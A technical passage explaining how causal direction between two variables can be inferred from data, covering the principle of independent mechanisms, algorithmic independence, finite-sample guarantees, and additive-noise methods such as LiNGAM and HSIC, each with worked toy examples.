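| **Independent mechanisms** | P(cause) contains no information about P(effect given cause). | If Y were the cause, P(Y = 1) would have to be exactly 0.34 to make the forward error rate constant. |
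| **Changing environments** | P(cause) can change while P(effect given cause) stays the same, and vice versa. | If P(X = 1) rises to 0.5, the forward error rate stays at 10%, but both backward error rates change. |

The groups overlap, and Mooij and colleagues think that all the methods they review exploit complexity in some way. If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a distribution, independent mechanisms imply that describing the joint distribution in the causal direction is at least as simple as describing it in the reverse direction. Methods based on changing environments need data from more than one setting, so they use more than a single joint distribution.

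### What finite samples can guarantee

Even if the exact joint distribution would identify the direction, researchers have only a finite sample, and identifiability alone does not tell them how likely they are to be wrong. Genin and Mayo-Wilson (2024), in *Success Concepts for Causal Discovery*, compare several guarantees that a method might offer:

- **Uniform decidability.** There is a sample size, known in advance, beyond which the method is probably right, whichever model is true.
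- **Statistical decidability.** The method eventually finds the right answer, and its chance of giving a wrong one is below a chosen limit at every sample size. Until the evidence is clear, it may give no answer.
- **Progressive solvability.** The method eventually finds the right answer, and its chance of giving that answer never falls by more than a chosen amount as the sample grows. It may retract an earlier answer.
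- **Decidability in the limit.** The method eventually finds the right answer, but there may be no limit on its errors before then.

Decidability in the limit is a weak guarantee, because a method could satisfy it even if it guessed the direction at random until it had 100,000 observations and only then analysed the data.

In 2020, Genin and Mayo-Wilson proved that uniform decidability is impossible for LiNGAM, even without hidden confounders. They explain why with two coins, exactly one of which is biased. If the bias can be arbitrarily small, no number of tosses fixed in advance is enough to find the biased coin reliably. Similarly, a very weak effect of X on Y produces almost the same data as a very weak effect of Y on X. A known minimum bias would solve the problem for the coins, but Genin and Mayo-Wilson think the assumptions needed for uniform guarantees in causal discovery are implausible.

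They also proved that if one of the two variables causes the other, the direction is statistically decidable. In the coin example, this corresponds to tossing until a confidence interval rules out one of the two possibilities, though nobody knows in advance how long that will take. If it is also possible that neither variable causes the other, the problem is no longer statistically decidable, but it is progressively solvable. A method can answer "no effect" until the data rule that out, and then name a direction.

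Hidden confounders make the guarantees weaker still. Genin (2021), in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, proved that the direction is then decidable only in the limit, even assuming faithfulness. The proof starts with a model in which X causes Y without confounding and constructs a series of confounded models in which Y causes X, with distributions that converge to that of the original model. At any sample size where a method would probably answer "X causes Y" for the original model, it would probably give the same answer for some model in the series, where it is wrong.

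The construction uses the fact that the sum and the difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent, which also made the linear example reversible. All the noise terms in Genin's models are non-Gaussian, but some have a Gaussian component, meaning that they are the sum of a Gaussian variable and another variable independent of it. Genin and Mayo-Wilson later showed that statistical decidability returns if no linear combination of the noise terms has such a component. Noise with a fixed upper or lower bound always meets this condition.

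Erosheva and two co-authors ran simulations that show the practical value of allowing a method to give no answer. They compared DirectLiNGAM, a standard algorithm that always names a direction, with a procedure that tests each direction separately. If the tests reject only one direction, the procedure chooses the other. If they reject both, the model is probably wrong, and if they reject neither, the sample may be too small or the direction unidentifiable. In each setting, X caused Y, and the researchers generated 100 data sets of 3,000 observations:

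| Setting | DirectLiNGAM | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear, clearly non-Gaussian noise** | 100 right | 100 right |
| **Linear, slightly non-Gaussian noise** | 96 right, 4 wrong | 70 right, 30 undecided |
| **Linear, everything Gaussian** | 45 right, 55 wrong | 100 undecided |
| **Moderately curved relationship** | 100 wrong | 100 undecided |

With Gaussian data, DirectLiNGAM did no better than chance, as the theory predicts. Its failure on curved data is more worrying because it consistently gave the wrong direction. Repeating the analysis on resampled data, a common check of a result's stability, gave the same wrong answer every time. Genin and Mayo-Wilson's guarantees do not cover this case because the guarantees require a linear relationship.

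## What does it mean that P(cause) and P(effect given cause) are independent?

The principle of independent mechanisms is the assumption that P(cause) and P(effect given cause) contain no information about each other. In the toy table, X is 1 with probability 0.3, and Y copies X with an error probability of 0.1. These two numbers are independent in the sense that each could have been chosen without knowing the other. The variables X and Y are still dependent, because Y usually has the same value as X. The principle is easily misread as a claim that the cause and the effect are themselves independent.

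This is not statistical independence either. To test whether two variables are statistically independent, we need many joint observations of them. But as Weinberger, Williams and Woodward point out in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, a data set has only one P(cause) and one P(effect given cause), so there is no sample of distributions in which to look for a correlation.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) describes the process that generates a system's variables as made up of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". This combines two ideas. Modules don't influence each other if one can change while the other stays the same, and they don't inform each other if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Modules that can change separately may still inform each other, for instance if the same engineer set both to match. A third, algorithmic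 definition makes the idea of shared information precise.

### Autonomy: one can change without the other

The idea of autonomy comes from econometrics. According to Schölkopf, Trygve Haavelmo assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of a model leaves the others unchanged, and Ragnar Frisch thought the most basic question about any relation was how autonomous it is. Pearl's do-operator relies on Haavelmo's assumption.

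Janzing and Garrido Mejia's elementary actions are autonomous changes of this kind. In the toy example, one such action might raise P(X = 1) to 0.6, and another might double the copying error rate to 20%:

| | Original | P(X = 1) raised to 0.6 | Error rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P(X = 1)** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **P(Y = 1 given X = 1)** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **P(Y = 1 given X = 0)** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
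| **P(Y = 1)** | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| **P(X = 1 given Y = 1)** | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| **P(X = 1 given Y = 0)** | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

When X causes Y, each change affects either P(X) or P(Y given X), but it affects both P(Y) and P(X given Y).

Schölkopf expects the same pattern in data from real weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature may differ considerably. But P(temperature given altitude) should be similar in both countries because it describes the same physics, while P(altitude given temperature) should differ.

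Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, requires the change in the cause to come from an intervention on the cause alone. Replacing the German stations with Norwegian ones would change the latitude as well as the distribution of altitudes, so P(temperature given altitude) would also change, even though altitude is still a cause of temperature.

Woodward compares autonomy to the separation of laws from initial conditions in physics. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a wide range of masses and distances, so we can't work out the masses of two bodies from the law, or the law from the masses.

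### Uninformativeness: one is no help in guessing the other

We can't check autonomy directly from a single joint distribution, but we can ask whether knowing either P(cause) or P(effect given cause) would help us guess the other. Woodward treats this as a stand-in for autonomy, and perhaps a fallible one.

In *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Janzing (2021) describes a ball rolling through a device with three entrances at the top and three exits at the bottom. Entrance 1 leads to a fork, where the ball goes to either exit 2 or exit 3. Entrances 2 and 3 both lead to exit 1. With no other information, each entrance should get a probability of 1/3, because the layout of the channels should not affect a guess about where the ball goes in. Each branch of the fork then gets 1/6. Giving each of the four possible paths a probability of 1/4 would instead give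 entrance 1 a probability of 1/2, just because it leads to two exits.

The device has the same layout when turned upside down, but the probability of a path depends on which way the ball travels. If the ball enters at the bottom, the path between exit 2 and entrance 1 has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/6. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, a ball that took this path is twice as likely to have entered at the bottom as at the top.

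In the toy table, we can work out one reverse factor, P(Y), from the other, P(X given Y), if we know that Y copies X with the same error rate for both values of X. The odds that X = 1 are 27 to 7 when Y = 1, and 3 to 63 when Y = 0. Multiplying these odds gives 9/49. Its square root, 3/7, is the overall odds that X = 1, so P(X = 1) is 0.3. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 81. Its square root, 9, is the odds of a correct copy, so the error rate is 0.1. P(Y = 1) must then be 0.34. In the causal direction, however, we can't infer anything about P(X = 1) from the error rate.

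### Algorithmic independence

How much one object helps someone guess another depends on what else that person knows. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) instead uses the lengths of computer programs to measure how much information one object gives about another. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. A million zeros have a low complexity. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will print them.

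The algorithmic mutual information of two objects s and t is the number of bits saved by compressing them together instead of separately:

I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t)

Two objects are algorithmically independent if their algorithmic mutual information is zero. Here and below, equations and inequalities hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the objects.

Janzing and Schölkopf show why a long match between two objects is not enough to show that they are connected. If two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, they seem to have communicated, unless the digits are the start of π, which both may have thought of independently. A short program can print those digits, so the two strings share very little information, however long they are.

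To apply this to causes, they picture P(X) as a property of a source that emits values of X, and P(Y given X) as a property of a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. If the two distributions share a lot of information, the source and the machine must have some connection besides the values that pass between them, such as a common designer. Without such a connection, they should be algorithmically independent. The shortest description of the joint distribution then consists of separate descriptions of the two factors. Lemeire and Dirkx had already proposed this as a postulate. If X is the cause:

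K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X))

An inequality between the two directions follows in two steps:

1. P(Y) and P(X given Y) together determine the joint distribution, since we only have to multiply them. A program for each, plus a short instruction to multiply, is therefore a program for P(X,Y). It may not be the shortest one, so K(P(X,Y)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X given Y)). This is true whichever variable is the cause.
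2. If X is the cause, the postulate lets us replace the left-hand side with K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)).

The result is:

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X given Y))

In *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, Marx and Vreeken (2021) use this to infer the causal direction by choosing the one with the shorter total description. The two descriptions differ in length by the amount of information that P(Y) and P(X given Y) share. Janzing and Schölkopf proved that the longer description is at most twice as long as the shorter one.

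The rule compares descriptions of distributions and would not work on the two columns of data themselves. Marx and Vreeken point out that describing the first column, and then the second given the shortest program for the first, takes as many bits as starting with the second. This is the algorithmic counterpart of the product rule of probability, which also treats both directions alike. The two directions differ only because the rule requires each factor to be described without reference to the other.

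### When the reverse factors share information

In an example from Janzing and Schölkopf, X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is Gaussian with a mean that depends on X. Suppose the mean of Y is 7 when X = 1 and 3 when X = −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. P(Y) then has two humps, and P(X = 1 given Y) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 between them. The curve must cross 0.5 at Y = 5, midway between the humps, and its steepness depends on their width and the distance between them, so P(Y) already determines the curve.

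If Y were the cause, this match would be a coincidence. If the curve had crossed 0.5 at 6 instead, the cases with X = −1 would include some from the upper hump, and their distribution would have a second, smaller peak just below 6. The joint distribution would no longer consist of two Gaussians. Janzing and Schölkopf reject Y as the cause because of the match, without having to consider the other direction.

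They also give a general reason to expect such matches, based on counting. Suppose P(X) is one of 1,000 possible distributions and P(Y given X) is one of 1,000 possible mechanisms. Each takes about 10 bits to specify, or 20 in total. But P(Y) and P(X given Y) both depend on both choices, so each may be one of a million possibilities and take about 20 bits to specify, or 40 in total.

The reverse factors do not always share information. Marx and Vreeken name the linear Gaussian model as an exception. If both means are zero, the forward description needs three numbers: the variance of X, the slope and the noise variance. The backward description also needs three, and any valid choice of them gives a valid model, so none is redundant. The toy example with a fair coin for X is another exception.

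The algorithmic postulate is most useful for distributions that take many bits to describe, because very simple ones have little information to share. In the toy table, each probability takes about 7 bits to write to two decimal places. Describing the table in the causal direction takes two probabilities and in the reverse direction three, so the difference is about 7 bits. The unspecified constant in the inequality could easily be larger than that, so the postulate can't firmly settle the causal direction for this table.

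No program can compute K for every object, so practical methods use computable stand-ins. Researchers also never know the exact joint distribution, and *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes that this makes it hard to give the postulate empirical content.

### Why should the principle hold?

Janzing and Schölkopf treat the independence of mechanisms as a starting point. Another possible approach is to justify it by extending Reichenbach's idea from variables to mechanisms. If two objects that share information must have some causal connection, then mechanisms without a connection should share no information. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) formalises this by adding each mechanism to the causal graph as a node with no arrows into it. Janzing and Schölkopf reject this justification within their own theory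 because it would be circular, since they derived the link between shared information and causation from a model that already assumes independent mechanisms.

Physics offers a different kind of support. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, postulate that a system's initial state is algorithmically independent of the law that governs it, provided that whoever or whatever prepared the state had no knowledge of the law. From this they derive a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Let s be the initial state of a closed system, and let D be a one-to-one rule that turns it into a later state, D(s):

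1. Since s and D are independent, knowing D doesn't shorten the description of s. So K(s) = K(s given D).
2. Anyone who knows D can calculate D(s) from s, and s from D(s). So K(s given D) = K(D(s) given D).
3. Knowing D can't make D(s) harder to describe. So K(D(s) given D) ≤ K(D(s)).

These steps show that K(s) ≤ K(D(s)), so the complexity of the state never falls. The physicist Charles Bennett had proposed using the Kolmogorov complexity of a microscopic state as its entropy, and by that definition entropy never falls either.

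For example, we can model a gas as a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each empty or occupied by a particle. If the particles fill a block of 20 by 30 cells in one corner, a program can describe the arrangement with just those two numbers, about 9 bits, plus a fixed instruction. A typical disordered arrangement takes about 10,000 bits to describe. The gas can spread out from the corner under almost any law of motion. To gather in the corner, it would have to start in a disordered state that exactly suited the law.

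Janzing and colleagues treat the initial state as the cause and the final state as the effect. They imagine particles flying straight at a wall with an uneven surface and a line close to the wall. Each particle crosses the line at height x, bounces off the wall at an angle that depends on the surface there, and crosses the line again at height y. If the particles arrive evenly spread, they return bunched at some heights and thinned out at others. Where a small change in x changes y by only half as much, for instance, the returning particles are twice as dense. The distribution of y therefore contains information about the wall, while the distribution of x does not.

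In this example, the heights are less evenly spread after the collision than before it. Assuming that the more even distribution came later would therefore give the wrong order, while checking for information about the wall would give the right one.

Schölkopf uses the same idea to explain why photographs show the past and not the future. Light contains information about an object only after bouncing off it. The microscopic laws of physics also allow the reverse, in which scattered light hits the object and leaves as a perfectly ordered beam, but the scattered light would have to match the object's exact shape before reaching it.

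This argument ties the principle to the arrow of time but does not fully explain either. The law D applies equally well forward and backward in time. The asymmetry comes from the postulate, which requires only the initial state to be independent of D. If we imposed this requirement on the final state instead, the same proof would show that complexity never rises.

Williams (2022), in *Entanglement, Complexity, and Causal Asymmetry in Quantum Theories*, draws on the philosopher Tim Maudlin for a reason to expect the independence at the start of a process rather than at its end. A good explanation starts from a state that we can specify without knowing what the laws will do to it. We can specify "all the particles are in one corner" this way, but not "the particles are in one of the disordered states that will end up in a corner", because even a slight change to the laws would change which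 states those are. Williams makes a similar argument about quantum systems. Interactions almost always entangle them, so that they no longer have separate states, and almost never disentangle them. If one of two states is entangled and the other is not, the unentangled one is very probably the cause. Williams concedes that this is of little practical use, because no measurement can show that a state has exactly zero entanglement.

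Weinberger and colleagues give more ordinary physical reasons why many variables are effectively independent. Gravity and electromagnetism weaken with distance, large objects are usually electrically neutral, and collisions with surrounding molecules soon erase the correlations that earlier collisions created. These facts also make it less surprising that whatever sets a cause often doesn't interact with the mechanism that the cause acts on.

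### Where the principle fails

The postulate of Janzing and colleagues requires that the preparation of the initial state use no knowledge of the mechanism. People who design or control systems often have and use this knowledge.

Suppose an operator controls P(X = 1) in the toy example and wants Y to be 1 in 34% of cases. If the copying error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the operator has to lower P(X = 1) from 0.30 to about 0.23. P(Y = 1) then stays at 0.34, but P(X = 1 given Y = 1) falls from 0.79 to 0.55. We would expect the same pattern if Y were the cause and the mechanism that produces X from Y had changed.

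Thermostats produce this pattern. Heating affects indoor temperature, but a well-regulated house stays at about 20 degrees while the heating varies with the weather and the insulation. A thermostat involves feedback, which the simplified cause-effect problem excludes. But an engineer will create a similar match without feedback by calculating how much heat each house loses and choosing the radiators accordingly.

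Independence also fails in markets. If a shop sells 100 − 2p items at a price of p, its revenue is highest at a price of 25. If buyers are more sensitive to price and it sells 100 − 4p items, revenue is highest at 12.5. A seller who knows the demand curve will set the price accordingly, so the distribution of prices contains information about how price affects sales. The same is true when a government sets a tax according to how people respond to it, or a doctor adjusts a dose to a patient's sensitivity.

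Evolution can break this independence by adapting the mechanism to the cause. Suppose natural selection has tuned a light-sensitive cell so that it uses every level of response equally often. Its response must then rise steeply over the light levels that are common in its environment and slowly over those that are rare. The distribution of light therefore completely determines the response curve. The distribution of responses is flat whatever the shape of the curve, so it contains no information about the mechanism. Applying the principle would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the response causes the light.

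Schölkopf's examples of this independence failing come from vision. The Beuchet chair consists of two separate objects that look like a single chair from one viewpoint. People see a chair because the brain normally relies on objects being independent of where we view them from. A virtual reality headset constantly breaks this independence by tracking the wearer's head and adjusting the picture to match.

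Autonomy can also fail without any matching. Weinberger and colleagues discuss a hypothetical gene network that reorganises itself whenever someone disables one gene, changing causal relations throughout. They accept that real networks may behave like this. They consider it an open question whether it still makes sense to speak of "the" causal structure if the reorganisation is extensive enough.

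Defenders of the principle reply that the cases of matching don't refute it, because they show that a model with only two variables is missing something. If the factors share information in both directions, Janzing and Schölkopf reject both directions and infer a different structure, such as a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal cycle. In the heating example, the missing variable is the house's heat loss, which influences both the choice of radiators and how warm they make the rooms.

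The reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to refute, since any counterexample becomes evidence of a missing connection. The reply also works only if the match is visible in both directions. In the sensory cell example, the reverse direction passes the test, so someone applying the principle would have no reason to reject both directions and would get the wrong answer.

### Law, heuristic or prior?

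Few defenders of the principle present it as a law without exceptions. Woodward considers such independence an empirical feature of many systems, not part of the concept of causation. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward say that we have to check case by case how far a system has this and similar features, and that some systems may be impossible to analyze causally. By contrast, Janzing and Garrido Mejia build the principle into their definition of causation by elementary actions, but only relative to a chosen set of actions.

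Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, question whether independence can be the basis of causal direction if it holds only contingently. Normally, the heights of flagpoles are unrelated to the angle of the sun. But suppose someone blew up flagpoles over the course of a day so that, by coincidence, the heights of those still standing matched the angle of the sun. The poles would still cause their shadows, not the reverse. This example concerns two causes, but a coincidental match between a cause and a mechanism would also leave the causal direction unchanged. Elliott and Lange add that if independence is not part of what causation is, nobody has explained why it holds in our world or why it is so useful for finding causes.

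Their objection is strong against the view that independence is what makes something a cause, but weaker against using independence as evidence, because evidence can be reliable without being part of what it indicates. Janzing calls the principle informal and, in one version, assumes "by default" that separate mechanisms restrict the cause and the function that produces the effect.

The principle can also serve as a Bayesian prior, meaning the probabilities we assign before seeing the data. Janzing and Schölkopf note that we can read a distribution's complexity as the negative logarithm of its prior probability, so each extra bit halves that probability. A direction whose description is 10 bits longer than the other's would then start with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it.

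The weight this prior deserves depends on where the data came from. Nobody chose the heights of Germany's mountains based on how air cools with height, so it is reasonable to assume that altitude and the mechanism behind temperature are independent. For prices and sales, the same assumption would require sellers to set prices without considering how their customers respond.

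## How do additive-noise methods find the direction?

In an additive-noise model, the effect equals a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Additive-noise methods fit such a model in each direction and then examine the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. In the causal direction, the residuals are just the noise, so they should be independent of the cause. In the other direction, they usually depend on the supposed cause.

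### Linear models

Suppose X and E are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = X + E. Regressing Y on X recovers this equation, and the residuals are the values of E, so they are spread evenly between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X.

Regressing X on Y gives the line X = 0.5Y. The residuals average zero at every value of Y, but their spread shrinks as Y moves away from 0. If Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, so the residuals also range from −1 to 1. If Y is 1, X must be at least 0 because E can't be more than 1, so X lies between 0 and 1. The line predicts 0.5, so the residuals only range from −0.5 to 0.5. If Y is 2, X must be 1 and the residual is 0. On a scatter plot, the points fill a slanted parallelogram. Its vertical slices all have the same height, but its horizontal slices get narrower towards the top and bottom.

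The same calculation gives independent residuals in both directions if X and E are Gaussian. Darmois and Skitovich each proved in the 1950s that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. X and E both appear in Y = X + E and in the backward residual, 0.5X − 0.5E, so the residual must depend on Y if either X or E is non-Gaussian.

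Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, turned this into the LiNGAM method, which also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. The original version uses independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, such as two voices that each of two microphones has recorded together. In the uniform example, the independent signals are X and E. One column of the data contains only one of these signals and the other contains both, so the first column is the cause.

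DirectLiNGAM, a later version by Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), uses regression instead. For two variables, it fits a line in each direction and chooses the direction in which the residuals depend less on the input.

### Nonlinear models

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues extended the idea to curved relationships in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (2008). Their model is Y = f(X) + E, where f can be any function and E is independent of X. The distribution of Y given X then has the same shape for every value of X, and f only shifts it up or down. The distribution of X given Y, however, usually changes shape with Y.

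This is easy to see if f is not one-to-one. Suppose Y = X² + E and the noise is small. If Y is 4, X must be close to 2 or −2, so the residuals form two clumps around any curve fitted to predict X from Y. If Y is 0, X must be close to 0, and the residuals form only one clump.

One-to-one functions also reveal the direction, as long as they curve. Hoyer and colleagues use the example f(x) = x + x³ with Gaussian X and E. The curve is much steeper at X = 2 than at X = 0, so raising Y by 1 corresponds to raising X by about 0.7 near zero but by less than 0.1 near 2. The same amount of noise in Y therefore scatters X much more in the middle of the plot than towards the ends.

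Their main theorem shows how rarely a backward model exists. It assumes that the densities are smooth and never zero. If the same joint distribution also fits a model in which X is a function of Y plus independent noise, the density of X must satisfy an equation of this form:

(log p(x))‴ = A × (log p(x))″ + B

A and B depend on f and the noise distribution, but not on the distribution of X. Once f and the noise distribution are fixed, three numbers determine any solution of this equation, whereas the distribution of X can generally have infinitely many degrees of freedom. If P(X) arises independently of f and the noise distribution, it will almost never be one of these solutions. When X and E are both Gaussian, Hoyer and colleagues show that a backward model exists only if f is linear.

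Some exceptions are more surprising than the linear Gaussian one. Suppose Y = −X + E, where X and E both follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood of the year. LiNGAM can find the direction because it considers only linear models, and no linear backward model fits. But Hoyer and colleagues show that the curved backward model X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) plus independent noise fits perfectly, so a method that also allows curved functions cannot identify the direction.

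Another exception can occur when the data have gaps, which the theorem rules out by requiring densities that are never zero. Suppose X is uniform on the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. Let f be −1.5 on the lower interval and 1.5 on the upper one, and let the noise be uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The points then fill two squares evenly, and swapping X and Y leaves the plot unchanged.

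### The algorithm

Mooij and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. Regress Y on X to estimate the average of Y at each value of X. Then regress X on Y.
2. Calculate the residuals of both regressions.
3. Measure how strongly the residuals of the first regression depend on X, and how strongly those of the second depend on Y.
4. Choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

Any good regression method works if it doesn't overfit. A curve that passes through every point leaves residuals of zero, so a wrong model would look acceptable.

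Correlation is useless for step 3, because a well-fitted regression leaves residuals uncorrelated with the input, whichever variable is the input. Most researchers use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect any kind of dependence. For variables with only a few values, its simplest version compares each cell of the joint table with the product of its row and column totals, squares the differences and adds them up. The sum is zero only if the variables are independent.

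In continuous data, hardly any two values are exactly equal, so HSIC uses a measure of similarity called a kernel. A Gaussian kernel rates two equal values as 1 and two distant values as almost 0. HSIC then measures whether observations with similar inputs also tend to have similar residuals:

HSIC = average of k(i, j) × l(i, j) over all pairs of observations i and j

Here k(i, j) is the similarity between the inputs of observations i and j, and l(i, j) is the similarity between their residuals. Both are centred first by subtracting each observation's average similarity to the others, so that only unusual similarity counts. In the backward regression of the uniform example, any two observations with Y close to 2 have residuals close to 0, so their inputs and residuals are both unusually similar, which raises HSIC.

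Instead of measuring dependence, one can add up entropies. The entropy of a continuous variable measures how spread out its distribution is, and a variable that is uniform on an interval of length 2 has an entropy of 1 bit. Mooij and colleagues reproduce a lemma by Kpotufe and colleagues that compares the entropy of X plus that of the forward residuals with the entropy of Y plus that of the backward residuals. The direction with the smaller sum always has residuals that share less information with the input. In the uniform example, the forward sum is 1 + 1 = 2 bits and the backward sum is about 1.72 + 0.72 = 2.44 bits. The difference of 0.44 bits is the information that the backward residuals contain about Y.

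Mooij and colleagues proved that the HSIC version of the algorithm is consistent, meaning that its probability of choosing the right direction approaches 1 as the sample grows. The proof requires that an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction, that the regression error shrinks to zero, and that the kernel is suitable, for example a Gaussian kernel of fixed width. It mainly had to deal with the fact that an estimated curve always has some error, which makes the residuals depend slightly on the input even in the causal direction. Mooij and colleagues showed that this effect fades as the sample grows. Their theorem does not give a sample size at which the answer becomes reliable, and it does not apply to data that no additive noise model fits.

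### The binary case and finite factored sets

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf extended additive noise models to discrete variables in 2011, including models where addition wraps around, as on a clock. With only the values 0 and 1, this addition is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The toy table fits the model Y = X XOR N, where N is 1 with probability 0.1. N is 1 exactly when X and Y differ, so it is the residual in both directions, and we only need to check which variable it depends on.

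The error rate is the same for both values of X but differs between the two values of Y. The simplest version of HSIC is therefore zero for N and X. For N and Y, the probability that both are 1 is 0.07, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034. The difference is 0.036, and it has the same size for the other three combinations of N and Y, so HSIC is 4 × 0.036², or about 0.005. The algorithm chooses X as the cause.

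Scott Garrabrant draws the same inference in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), but he does not start from additive noise. He treats the possible states of the world as combinations of independent factors, like the results of separate dice. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history. Variables with no factors in common are independent, and Garrabrant assumes that the reverse also holds, so that independence is never a coincidence. This is similar to the faithfulness assumption for causal graphs. For the toy table, the argument has three steps:

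1. X and N are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Y and N together determine X, because X = Y XOR N. Every factor in X's history must therefore be in the history of Y or of N.
3. None of them is in N's history, so all of them are in Y's. X therefore comes before Y.

Peters and his co-authors treat XOR as part of a restriction on how causes produce effects. Garrabrant needs no such restriction, because N is a variable like any other, even though nobody recorded it separately. A causal graph that contains only X and Y cannot represent the independence of X and N, so the usual methods based on conditional independence miss it. However, Garrabrant's conclusion is about order in time and does not directly establish what would happen if someone set X.

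Both approaches would also fail if X were a fair coin. N would then be independent of both X and Y, so the additive noise model would fit in both directions. Garrabrant's argument would place X before Y and also Y before X, which is impossible unless N never varies. At least one of the independences would therefore have to be a coincidence, which he assumes does not happen.

### Why a backward cause would be a coincidence

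The identifiability theorem compares additive noise models only with one another. It does not rule out that Y causes X through some quite different mechanism, and that the data happen to fit an additive noise model from X to Y anyway. The uniform example shows what this would take. Y has a triangular distribution there, with a peak at 0 and limits at −2 and 2. Nature could produce exactly the same data by drawing Y first and then computing X as follows, where U is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y:

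X = 0.5Y + (1 − 0.5|Y|) × U

An additive-noise method would wrongly choose X as the cause, but only because the triangular distribution of Y precisely matches the way the noise shrinks as Y moves away from zero. If Y were uniform between −2 and 2 with the same mechanism, no additive-noise model would fit in either direction.

Dominik Janzing and Bastian Steudel generalise this argument in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*. They prove that if a smooth joint density fits an additive noise model from X to Y, then P(Y) and P(X given Y) satisfy this equation:

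(log p(y))″ = −∂²/∂y² log p(x given y) − (1/f′(x)) × ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x given y)

The equation holds at every x where the slope f′(x) is not zero, so we can pick any one such value. Apart from the slope at that point, everything on the right-hand side depends only on P(X given Y). Integrating twice gives log p(y) up to two constants, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes one of them. Someone who knows P(X given Y) therefore needs only a few extra numbers to work out P(Y), however complicated it is. If Y were the cause, its distribution would contain a great deal of information about the mechanism, which would violate the principle of independent mechanisms.

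For discrete variables with m values, where m is a prime number, Janzing and Steudel prove that P(Y) and P(X given Y) share at least K(P(Y)) − 2 log₂ m bits, up to an additive constant, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. For the toy table, the bound is about 5 bits, too few to outweigh the constant. With 101 values and no simple pattern, P(Y) could take about 700 bits to describe at the same precision, while the subtracted term is only about 13 bits. The inference is therefore more reliable when the distribution of the supposed effect is complex.

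The linear Gaussian case is again an exception, because knowing P(X given Y) does not shorten the description of a Gaussian P(Y).

### Noise that is not additive

Noise often isn't additive. For example, it can multiply the effect, as when an investment grows by a random percentage. If Y = X × N and both X and N are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log Y = log X + log N. This is a case of the post-nonlinear model, in which Y = g(f(X) + N) for some invertible function g. The function g can also represent a sensor's distortion of its readings. Zhang and Hyvärinen proved in 2009 that the causal direction in this model is identifiable except in five special classes, which include the linear Gaussian case. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) notes that post-nonlinear models are harder to fit than additive ones because the extra function must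 be estimated from the same data.

In a location-scale noise model, the cause can change the spread of the noise as well as the average of the effect: Y = f(X) + g(X) × N, where g is positive. Incomes, for instance, may vary more among people with many years of education than among people with few. Immer and colleagues showed in 2022 that the causal direction can still be identified except in special cases. The uniform example is one of these exceptions because its data fit a location-scale model in both directions. The backward equation for X above is such a model, with an average of 0.5Y and a spread of 1 − 0.5|Y|.

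More flexible models generally have this drawback. If a class of models is too narrow to contain the true mechanism, the method can give the wrong answer. Broadening the class makes it more likely to contain the true mechanism, but also more likely to contain a backward model that fits just as well.

### Where the methods fail

Even when the noise is additive, the evidence can be too weak to identify the direction. Hoyer and colleagues simulated Y = X + bX³ + E with 300 observations per dataset, varying b and the shape of the distributions. When b was zero and the distributions were Gaussian, both directions fit the data. As the curve became stronger or the distributions less Gaussian, their method more often rejected the backward model and kept the forward one. The method therefore needs large samples when real data are almost linear and almost Gaussian.

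Accuracy also depends on the amount of noise. Kap, Aleksandrova and Engel (2021), in *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, varied the scale of the noise from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the cause. They tested 12 measures of dependence or entropy on simulated data sets of 1,000 observations, with 100 data sets for each setting. When the effect was the sum of a uniform cause and uniform noise, HSIC was about 90% accurate only when the noise scale was between 0.18 and 6 times that of the cause. Outside that range, accuracy fell towards 50%, no better than guessing.

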